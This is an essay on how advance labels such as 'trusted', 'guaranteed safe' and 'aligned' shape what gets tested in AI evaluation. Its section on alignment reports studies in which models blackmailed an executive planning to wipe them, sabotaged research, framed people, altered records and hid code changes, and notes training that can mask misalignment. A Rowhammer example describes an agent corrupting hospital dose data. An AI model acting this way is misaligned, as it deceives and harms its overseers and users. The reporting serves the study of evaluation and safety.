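# How naming AI programs trusted, safe or ethical shapes what gets evaluated

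## Names, tests and the ways one could affect the other

An advance label is a word such as "safe", "trusted", "ethical" or "aligned" that people attach to an artificial intelligence (AI) program, product or test before anyone knows how it performs. Such labels are common. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million research program that funds tools for checking by mathematical proof whether software is correct. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. DecodingTrust is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) for language models. Tesla has for years sold a driver-assistance package as Full Self-Driving. In 2024 a group of researchers founded Safe Superintelligence Inc., before any superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, existed.

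People use names like these to state an aim, mark out a subject or claim a property, and a test could show only the claim to be false. ARIA is stating an aim when it says it wants software that comes with guarantees, so it would be odd to complain that it doesn't have such software yet. "Safety institute" marks out a subject, since a safety institute studies safety the way a cancer institute studies cancer, and the name doesn't imply that anything is safe. "Full self-driving" claims a property, because a buyer who sees it on an order form takes it to mean that the car will drive itself.

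A word like "safe" or "trustworthy" can have several senses, and a reader often can't tell which is meant. Safe Superintelligence Inc. deliberately combines them, describing safe superintelligence as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". The scholars whose conference papers *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed use "trustworthy" to name a field of study, while companies use it on sales pages to make a claim. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) accept "artificial intelligence" as an aspirational name for an academic department, but they argue that using words with several meanings in technical arguments causes confusion.

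### The routine called UNDERSTAND

The classic argument about names of this kind comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976). In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he scolded his own field for what he called wishful mnemonics, names that describe what researchers hope the parts of their programs will do. His example, which Mitchell (2021) revived in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, is a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. That researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", because he has assumed in the name what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

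The test works because a computer runs the program identically under either name. If people admire a program named UNDERSTAND but not the same program named G0034, they were admiring an English word. McDermott applied the same treatment to data. Programs of the time stored facts as links between labelled nodes, so that IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) was supposed to record that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming one node gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott said "looks much more dubious", in a line quoted in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*. That essay scrambles every name, giving G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell from this whether the program holds a fact about happiness or about hamburgers.

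In the same paper, McDermott also criticized researchers who list the faults of version I of a program and then behave as though version II already existed, a habit relevant to labels that come before results. Paine (2009), in a column that borrows McDermott's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, singles out this criticism as the best part. McDermott admitted to the habits he criticized. He argued from examples, often mockingly, and measured nothing. The renaming test can show that a name implies an ability the code doesn't provide, but not how many people the name misleads or how badly.

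One reply is that these names are shorthand. Engineers know that their program doesn't "understand", and a program full of G0034s would be unreadable. Mitchell accepts that the experts know this, but she thinks the shorthand still misleads the public and the press and can unconsciously influence how experts think. Her main addition was to apply the argument to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation, the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. When programs beat the human scores on these, newspapers reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell wrote that this was unsurprising given the names. But the benchmarks covered narrow versions of each skill, and many let programs score well by learning statistical shortcuts.

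Such a test can be narrow. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of another reading-comprehension task, built on news passages, in which 73% of the questions required only a single sentence of the passage and just 2% required several. Language models read far better now than when Mitchell wrote, so her remarks on what machines can't do are dated, but her objection to the inference still holds. The headline writers drew a conclusion about reading from a score on a dataset with "reading" in its title, and that inference was bad regardless of what later models could do.

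Mitchell was questioning construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether a benchmark they doubted ranks the models more like other tests with the same label or more like tests of something else. For the fairness portion of DecodingTrust, the average correlation was stronger by 0.14 with tests of knowledge than with other tests of bias (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). The scoring may explain this. A model must guess from details such as race, gender, age and education whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it loses marks when its guesses differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore score as less fair. This doesn't prove that the label is wrong, since "bias" may well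 cover several things that don't rise and fall together, a possibility Desai and colleagues raise for safety concepts generally.

### "Trustworthy" under another name

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald and Kopeinik, 2024) sorts existing definitions of trustworthy AI into six requirements: human agency and oversight, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, robustness and accuracy, privacy and security, and accountability. A hypothetical research program called Trustworthy AI could base its work plan on these requirements. If "trustworthy" were replaced with "G0034", no funder would pay for the program until someone explained what G0034 meant.

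Replacing "trustworthy" with a label like "G0034" leaves the list of six items that defines it, and much of that list is still usable. An engineer can measure accuracy on blurred images, or try to extract private records from a model. Running the model can't settle accountability, because that concerns who answers for the damage. But "G0034" is plainly an abbreviation for the six items, so it gives no reason to conclude that somebody ought to trust a system that passes them all. The word "trustworthy" suggested that people could rely on such a system even in respects that the list doesn't mention. For example, the list doesn't include by name the problem of a model behaving better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use.

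McDermott's loop did the same thing whatever he called it. But the people who carry out a research program can read its name, so calling it Trustworthy AI might change what they do.

### A few terms

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. An *evaluation* is any organised attempt to find out how an AI system behaves, such as paying three pharmacists to question the bot for a week. A *failure mode* is a specific way the system can go wrong, such as quoting an adult dose for a child. The *scope* of the evaluation is the set of failure modes it looks for. If the pharmacists check doses and drug interactions but not whether the bot reveals other customers' prescriptions, then privacy is out of scope, and a report that finds no problems is not evidence that the bot keeps prescriptions private.

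The other three terms concern the pharmacists. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by how someone describes the same facts or task. Pharmacists might approve a bot that is "right 95 times in 100" but balk at one that is "wrong 5 times in 100". *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes, as when a pharmacist who likes the bot asks it questions she expects it to get right. *Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A pharmacist who is 90% sure of each of fifty verdicts is well calibrated if 45 hold up and overconfident if only 30 do.

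### Four routes from a name to a result

The name might fix the scope of an evaluation, because whoever decides what a "fair" or "safe" system must avoid doing is likely to start from the ordinary sense of the word or from a definition a committee has already written under that heading. The European Commission's expert group published Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), strongly influenced how people later made trustworthiness measurable. They did so even though the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense and accused those who used the term of ethics washing.

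The name could also change the question evaluators ask, even if the list of failure modes stays the same. A pharmacist asked to confirm that a "safe" chatbot is safe could reasonably stop after a long run of good answers. If she were asked to find out how the same chatbot fails, those answers would mean she hadn't found the right question yet. Confirmation bias would do harm here because some evidence would never be collected.

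The name could also change how evaluators judge evidence they already have. For example, two pharmacists might read the same transcript, in which the bot tells a customer that a double dose is "probably fine". One records this as a dangerous error, while the other, who has been told that the product is safe, records it as clumsy wording. The difference between their judgments is a framing effect.

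Last, the name may influence readers after the evaluators have finished. Journalists, buyers and ministers mostly see a score and a title. Mitchell's headlines are an example. The public could believe too much even if the testing were excellent.

Each of these routes could work in either direction. A sceptical auditor may look harder at anything called safe in advance, and a reader who has seen too many "trusted" products may ignore the word. Evidence is needed to show whether there is an effect and which way it goes.

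### Something else may produce both

A match between a program's name and its tests is not by itself evidence that the name influenced the tests, because politics or money can produce both. For example, a scandal over biased hiring software might lead a government to fund a Fair AI program and require tests for bias in the grant terms. The scandal would then have caused both the name and the tests, and the ministry would have required the same tests if it had called the program Program 12. Causation can also run the other way, when people plan the tests first and then choose a name to suit them.

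Outside pressure can certainly change what research is called without changing the research itself. In 1984, in a passage Mitchell quotes, McDermott imagined what would follow a collapse in AI funding: "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, during the slump that did follow, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Presumably the research continued much as before under the new names.

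In the reverse case, the Safeguarded AI program kept its name while its work changed. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA later cancelled the technical area meant to develop machine-learning capabilities, for which it had set aside £18 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann explains that the money went to software tools instead, which would first be applied to cybersecurity. She attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. Neither reason concerns the word "safeguarded", which fits both plans.

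That is one program, and it doesn't show that names have no effect. A third cause can also influence tests through a name. For example, a minister might choose the word "safety" for reasons that matter at the time, and years later, staff who never met the minister might plan their tests to fit that word.

### Why the best evidence changes only the label

Suppose auditors report an average of three faults in systems sold as "safe" and five in systems sold without the word. The word may have made the auditors less careful. The "safe" systems may also have actually had fewer faults, or come from richer companies that had already fixed the obvious ones. The averages alone don't show which of these explains the difference.

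A researcher can test whether a name affects an audit by planting eight faults in one system and giving it to two groups of auditors, assigned at random, with a covering note that differs by one word. Suppose the auditors whose note says "safe" find three of the faults and the others find five. If the groups are large enough to rule out luck, the word made the difference, because the system, its funders and its politics are the same for both groups. Since the researcher knows where the faults are, she can also calculate recall, the share of real faults that each group detects (here 3/8 and 5/8). She should count false alarms as well, because an auditor who flags everything will find all eight faults. Researchers have run experiments of roughly this form on auditors and code reviewers.

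Even a simple test of a label's effect is hard to get right. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people three short stories about driver assistance. The stories used "trustworthy" for one group and "reliable" for the other. The groups did not differ detectably in how much they blamed the AI, held it accountable or felt confident using it. On a general questionnaire about the technology, the "trustworthy" group rated it easier to use and more benevolent, but the other ratings did not differ detectably. Those are two differences in thirteen comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 0.65 on average at the usual 5% threshold, so they are weak evidence of an effect. Each group had also first read a definition of its own word, attributed to experts, so the groups differed in more than the label. Every participant saw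 one of the two favourable words, so the study can't show what either does compared with no label.

Experiments like these work well for studying how a name affects an individual's thinking. They are much less useful for studying how it affects the scope of evaluation, because institutions set scope in committees over years, and nobody can randomly assign a name to a national institute. The closest substitute is an institute that changes its name but keeps the same staff, budget and legal powers. Such cases are rare because a government that renames an institute usually wants to change something else about it too.

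## What "trusted", "guaranteed safe" and "aligned" promise, and what is tested under them

A name can narrow an evaluation before anyone hires an evaluator. Specialists give an everyday word a technical meaning that they can check, and they keep using the word. People who test to the technical definition then have no reason to look for failures that count only under the everyday meaning. "Trusted", "guaranteed safe" and "aligned" all have this kind of gap.

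### Trusted

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the rules about who may read or change what. The word isn't praise, as it is when people call a doctor trusted. On a hospital computer, for example, the program that checks passwords is trusted because a bug in it could let a stranger read every patient's file. A text editor on the same computer is untrusted because a crash would only lose someone an hour's work, even if the editor is a much better program. Engineers call a component "trustworthy" if it deserves to be relied on, and many trusted components are not trustworthy.

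In this sense, a trusted component is a liability, and a good designer wants as few of them as possible. A company that advertises a "trusted platform" presumably means that the platform deserves trust. A buyer can't tell from the word alone whether the platform has passed any tests or is called trusted only because its failure would harm them.

The US Defense Department tried to make "trusted" a word that products had to earn. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, came out in 1983. It defined a trusted computer system as one with good enough safeguards in its hardware and software to handle information of several levels of secrecy at once. The revised preface of 1985, reproduced in *DoD STANDARD 5200.28*, describes four broad divisions of increasing protection. These contained seven classes:

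| Class | Name | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | Nothing: evaluators had examined the system and it met no higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Users log in and decide who may see their files |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | The system also records what each individual does |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Data carries labels such as "secret", which the system enforces whatever the file's owner wants |
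| B2 | Structured Protection | Developers state the policy mathematically and search for hidden ways to leak data |
| B3 | Security Domains | The enforcing part is tamper-resistant, checks every access and is small enough to analyse |
| A1 | Verified Design | The same functions as B3, plus a mathematical proof about the design |

The name of the top class, A1 "Verified Design", was accurate, but a reader could mistake it for a claim that the program itself had been verified. An A1 system did nothing that a B3 system didn't do, but its developers had better evidence. They wrote a mathematical specification of the design and proved that it fitted the security policy. They argued less formally that the code matched the design, and the Orange Book left proofs about source code to a chapter on what might come "beyond" A1.

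The grades mostly concerned keeping secrets, so a high grade was little evidence that a system's records were accurate or that it would be running when needed. They also covered only single machines. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the seven classes were explicitly directed at standalone computers, so connecting two B2 machines created an ungraded network. Evaluators graded products rather than installations, so a C2 system kept its grade even if its administrator gave everybody the master password.

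The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) concluded that these and other shortcomings, which specialists had debated for years, made the Orange Book only an interim stage. The military was the customer and worried about leaks, so it would probably have ordered the same tests under any title, and blaming the word "trusted" for the shortcomings would be a mistake. The Orange Book also handled its label better than most. The word came with a letter and a number, products that failed got their own grade, and a buyer could look up what a grade such as C2 covered.

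### Guaranteed safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing much of today's testing with mathematics, because testers can miss things. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Under the proposal, AI systems would come with a guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification within the world model, and produces a proof or a numerical bound that other people can check.

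The technical definition of "guaranteed safe" is weaker than an ordinary product guarantee, which leads buyers to expect a working product or at least a refund. A system qualifies if its verifier supplies a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, an "asymptotic guarantee" or something comparable. With an asymptotic guarantee, the risk estimate would become correct if the computation ran forever. After a week it might still be far too low, because the search could have missed an entire way of failing. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a better verifier, but their definition still counts a system with only an asymptotic guarantee as "guaranteed safe".

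Even a full proof holds only within the world model, so a system can be breached without any mistake in the proof. They mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Suppose an AI agent and a hospital's dosing software share a computer, and the operating system has to stop the agent from changing the hospital's data. Let *m(a)* be the bit stored at memory address *a*, and *owner(a)* the program that is allowed to change it.

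- **World model:** when a program writes a value *v* to address *a*, the new memory *m′* has *m′(a) = v*, and *m′(b) = m(b)* for every other address *b*. Reading changes nothing.
- **Specification:** no action by a program changes an address that another program owns.
- **System:** the operating system refuses every write by program *p* to address *a* unless *owner(a) = p*.

The proof is that a read changes nothing and a permitted write changes only address *a*, which *p* owns. No single action changes another program's memory, so no sequence of actions does either.

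But on many real memory chips, reading one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly disturbs the electric charge in the rows beside it and can flip a bit there. Engineers call this Rowhammer. If the hospital stores a dose of 10 milligrams as 00001010 and the agent reads the neighbouring row several hundred thousand times, one bit can flip, changing the stored value to 01001010, or 74 milligrams. The agent never wrote to the hospital's memory, and the operating system never allowed a forbidden write. The proof is valid, but the patient gets seven times the dose because the world model wrongly assumed that reading memory changes nothing.

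### Whether a better model answers the objection

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to the whole scheme in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says its proponents haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". In the hospital case, the question shifts from whether the agent could corrupt a dose to whether the world model includes everything that can flip a bit. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers list what they fear and work on it directly. Another critic, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes a similar point with the Perseverance lander, which set a rover down on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing.

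The post that quotes this critic defends the approach mainly by arguing that a world model needn't be exact so long as it is *sound*, meaning that every statement in it is true. A model can include the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. For the hospital's computer, engineers could replace the assumption that reading changes nothing with the assumption that any access may change any bit within two rows, in any way. This is much too pessimistic, but the model can still be sound. The old proof fails under the new assumption, as it should, but if the engineers leave two empty rows between one program's memory and the next, they can prove the specification again, and the guarantee then covers Rowhammer.

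That is a good reply to the complaint that models are inexact, but a weaker one to the complaint that they are incomplete. Somebody had to know about Rowhammer to write the new assumption, and a chip that disturbs cells three rows away would break the guarantee again. The post's second defence is a monitor that watches the running system for anything the model didn't predict and then hands control to a simpler backup. This could catch surprises that nobody listed, if the monitor detects them before the nurse gives the injection.

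Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much the safety guarantee depends on the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for *n* steps, then the system will stay safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *ε* is one in a thousand, that bound is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. This is one reason proponents suggest verifying a system for a short period and then verifying it again. But the proof does not establish *ε*, which has to be estimated separately. Before Rowhammer was discovered, an engineer would probably have estimated it to be very near zero.

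Critics also doubt that anyone can model something as complicated as a human body or an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate enough models are possible. This seems too quick, because it shows at most that the AI has such a model. The proposal works best with a model that people can read and audit, and they also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest having the model allow for a range of human behaviour instead. That is sound, but fewer useful systems will pass as the range widens.

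Their more convincing answer is that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down, where a regulator can dispute them. That is an advantage over a private test suite, but it is a better reason to call the approach auditable than to call it guaranteed.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program began as an attempt to put this proposal into practice, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) contains his account of how the program dropped its machine-learning work. He was about to choose a team for that work and told colleagues he would probably select nobody. One asked why they didn't stop right then, and they did. ARIA later also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. By late November 2026 it was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million,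 and the program is due to end in 2027.

The tests under the new plan are tougher than a reader might expect from a program with "safeguarded" in its name. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA asked for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and set aside £2–3 million for an independent "red team" to attack what they built. In each eight-week cycle, the builders get six weeks, the attackers get one, and everybody spends the last week on what went wrong. ARIA explained that the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit real attacks, and the trusted computing base (all the hardware and software that the security depends on) may rest on assumptions that fail in use. Much of this matches Hatfield-Dodds's concerns. The name may have affected the program in other ways, but it didn't stop ARIA from funding a search for flaws that the proofs don't cover.

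The scope is still narrower than the name suggests. ARIA's security claim excludes phishing and other trickery, badly configured systems, supply-chain tampering and physical side channels, such as reading a secret from a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide, so attacks responsible for the other 60–70% would remain even if everything worked and everyone adopted it. ARIA states the exclusions openly and says they need other defences, but someone who knew only the program's name wouldn't guess them.

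These omissions will matter more as AI makes proofs easier to produce. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, though only 27% in another. ARIA expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then check carefully.

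In May 2026 ARIA listed the program under the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI". By November it had moved it to the heading "Trust Everything, Everywhere". In the Orange Book's vocabulary, a system in which everything is trusted is about the worst one could build, though ARIA presumably meant the new heading to sound appealing.

### Aligned

Researchers usually call a model aligned if it behaves as its developers or users intend. To most people, the word suggests something broader, an AI that is on our side even when nobody is watching it and when it has become smarter than we are. Specialists use both senses. A post titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal document at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". A journalist could quote either the title or that description, but the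 two are consistent if the description is about how today's models mostly behave and the title is about ensuring that much more capable models are aligned.

In July 2023 OpenAI gave the name "superalignment" to the harder problem of steering AI much smarter than people, and announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve it within four years. The team, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024, had no such AI to experiment on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained the large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They then measured how far the large model outperformed the small one.

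They measured this as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher about as good as GPT-2 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 after the researchers changed the training to let the student favor its own confident answers over the teacher's. Results were much worse on predicting which of two replies people will prefer, the task nearest to how companies train chatbots, where plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap.

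All of these scores measure accuracy on language questions, chess puzzles and human preferences. "Superalignment" suggests an AI that deceives its makers or resists being switched off, and the experiments didn't test for either. The setup gave the student model no incentive to deceive its teacher, whereas people fear that a superhuman AI might deceive its supervisors. Burns and colleagues acknowledged the differences between their setup and the real problem, and it was a sensible first experiment. Still, a headline announcing progress in superalignment would have misled most readers about what had improved.

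### A good score on the wrong test

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-authored a study of misbehaviour much closer to what "aligned" ought to rule out. It builds on Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which placed models in fictional companies and gave them a reason to do harm. In one scenario, an AI agent learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

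Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour away. They tested whether models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime in scenarios designed to tempt them. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

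Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. From the test result alone, a company could have announced that it had nearly solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after some training of this kind, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

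Other training did carry over. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself is never in the trap. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this improved the trap scores as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Someone who sees only a low blackmail rate therefore can't tell whether a model has learned something general or has learned to recognise a trap. The experiments used small and mid-sized models, and the audits cover a limited set of failures, so even the better result falls well short of showing that a model is aligned in the everyday sense.

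One of their checks resembles McDermott's renaming test, except that the name changed what the program did. In a story about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. An evaluator who always called the model Claude would have overestimated how well it behaves in general.

After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic tested frontier models in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Afterwards, a model still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Taken with the advice experiment,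 these results suggest that alignment training can generalise well but that nobody should assume it has.

### Naming a program after its goal

These names can fairly be defended as statements of aim. A malaria eradication program's name isn't dishonest just because people still catch malaria. Such a name can also be useful, because it gives outsiders a standard to hold the program to. Anyone who asked in 2024 what weak-to-strong training had to do with deception was holding the work to the standard implied by the word "superalignment".

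The malaria program can use this defence because everyone knows that malaria still exists. Outsiders can't easily see whether an AI is aligned or a piece of software is safe, so they're more likely to take the name as a sign of how far the work has progressed. The defence fails when the word is applied to what the program produces. If a company calls a chatbot "aligned" because its alignment team trained it, the company is making a claim about the chatbot, and the team's intentions are no excuse if the chatbot blackmails someone.

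"Guaranteed safe" is particularly prone to this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues put "Towards" in their title, which concedes that the goal has not been reached, but they also define the phrase as a category that a finished system can belong to. A vendor whose product met the definition with an asymptotic guarantee could label it "guaranteed safe" and be technically correct. In 1983, the Orange Book partly addressed this problem by requiring vendors to earn a class such as C2. A verified firewall would similarly be labelled as resisting attacks sent over the network, assuming that the chip works as documented, and as offering no protection if an employee gives his password to a caller.

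## How a name is turned into a list of things to check

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group chose "Trustworthy AI" as its "north star", and then had to decide what a developer should check before using the phrase. There was no agreed list of requirements for "trustworthy AI", whereas a vendor in 1983 could look up exactly what the Orange Book required of a "trusted" system.

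### From a word to seven requirements

*Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the first public version from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), starts by defining trustworthy AI as AI that is technically robust and has an "ethical purpose", meaning that it respects fundamental rights, the law and core values. The draft then derives principles from rights, and derives values that a company can act on from those principles. In its own example, the right to dignity leads to a principle of autonomy, because people with dignity should make their own choices. Autonomy then leads to informed consent, because people can't choose without enough information. A company could then check, for instance, whether its app explains what it does with a photo before anyone uploads one.

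Very little of this came from the word "trustworthy". The draft took its five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, operate transparently) from AI4People, which had published them as a framework for a "Good AI Society". Four of them came from medical ethics. Two members of the group, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, had helped write that framework. If the group had called its subject Ethical AI or Good AI, it would probably have started from the same five principles.

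The draft turned these into ten requirements. It drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the final version of April 2019 had seven requirements. In plain words, they are:

- people stay in charge of the system and can overrule it
- the system is reliable, secure and safe
- it protects personal data, and the data it uses are sound
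- people can find out how it reaches its results
- it treats people fairly, and everyone can use it
- it is good for society and the environment
- somebody answers for what it does

The group mostly merged requirements, combining robustness with safety, for example, and privacy with data governance. This reduced the ten requirements to six, and the group added societal and environmental well-being as a seventh.

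Organisations then tested a draft list of questions, and in July 2020 the group published the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The European Commission describes it as a self-assessment checklist, so the system's developer usually answers the questions.

### What the group removed

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He shared the job with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

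The red lines had already been softened before the public saw them. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a law firm's note, mentions an earlier leaked draft that listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". By December 2018 the heading was "critical concerns", and the group admitted that its members disagreed about how concerning these uses were. The entry on autonomous weapons included the argument that they might reduce collateral damage. The final version still discusses these uses but no longer rules any of them out. It contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and refers to concerns and to tensions between principles that developers should weigh up and document.

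The section on long-term risks shrank much further. The December draft discussed AI that might become conscious, make moral judgements of its own, or improve itself without supervision until it no longer shared human values. It called these scenarios speculative and perhaps very improbable, but potentially very harmful, and recommended investing to reduce the uncertainty. The final version mentions them only in a footnote, which says that some members considered them possible long-term risks and many others considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Dignum had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in.

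There is a sensible case for leaving such scenarios out of guidelines for developers. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays can't do anything about machine consciousness, and a warning about it might distract the hospital from checking whether the software misses tumours. That case doesn't apply to the draft's recommendation, which was only that somebody keep studying the scenarios. The draft's assumption that all AI was "domain-specific" also stopped being true within about five years, when a single chatbot could write poems, debug code and explain a tax form. This doesn't make the other scenarios likely, but it suggests that the members who were sure about the distant future were overconfident.

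Even in December, the red lines and the long-term risks were in a separate chapter on ethical purpose, not among the ten requirements. The assessment list was organised around the requirements, so a developer working through its questions would probably not have come across the red lines or the risks in either version. The cuts had less effect on what anyone would have tested than on what the guidelines condemned.

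### Was it ethics washing?

Metzinger called the process ethics washing. On slides he presented at the European Parliament in March 2019, he defined this as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that companies hoping to profit from AI had built an "industry" of it.

Some facts fit his charge. The guidelines were voluntary, and a company that ignored them faced no penalty. Klöver and Fanta also report that the group suspended its discussion of new laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines.

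But regulation did follow. The European Commission says the seven requirements guided its later legislation, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts live face recognition by police, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Three of the four red lines became law in narrower form, but the fourth didn't because the Act excludes military systems. If the companies hoped guidelines would replace regulation, they failed. They may have delayed it, but nobody can say for certain.

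In the op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on their subject. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on text that the group didn't adopt, shared his disappointment and quoted his praise for the guidelines' legal basis in European fundamental values.

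Klöver and Fanta, whose article is mostly critical, found the details "remarkably concrete". Earlier codes of practice had offered words like transparency and equality. This one told developers to assess, before building anything, whether a system would affect rights such as freedom of expression. It also said that people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives. Researchers were still working out how to produce such explanations, but a developer can do much more with an instruction like that than with "be transparent".

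### The name or the people who wrote the list

The title "Trustworthy AI" can't explain why the long-term section shrank to a footnote between December and April, because the title didn't change. The group's membership is a more likely explanation. Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies, or 26 (half the group) if lobbying associations are included, and four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told them that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, got the term "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account comes largely from people who lost the argument.

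Industry influence could explain the loss of the red lines, but it doesn't explain the long-term section well. The two members who threatened to leave over that section were academics. Another member, Jaan Tallinn, had an obvious interest in keeping it, since he co-founded CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival. Bergmann, who helped draw up the red lines, came from industry.

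How the group worked may have mattered as much as who was in it. Metzinger's slides show that it aimed for consensus on each chapter. When a group needs consensus, a few members who are willing to walk out can remove almost anything, leaving only what nobody strongly objects to. A group with more philosophers might have kept the red lines and argued over something else.

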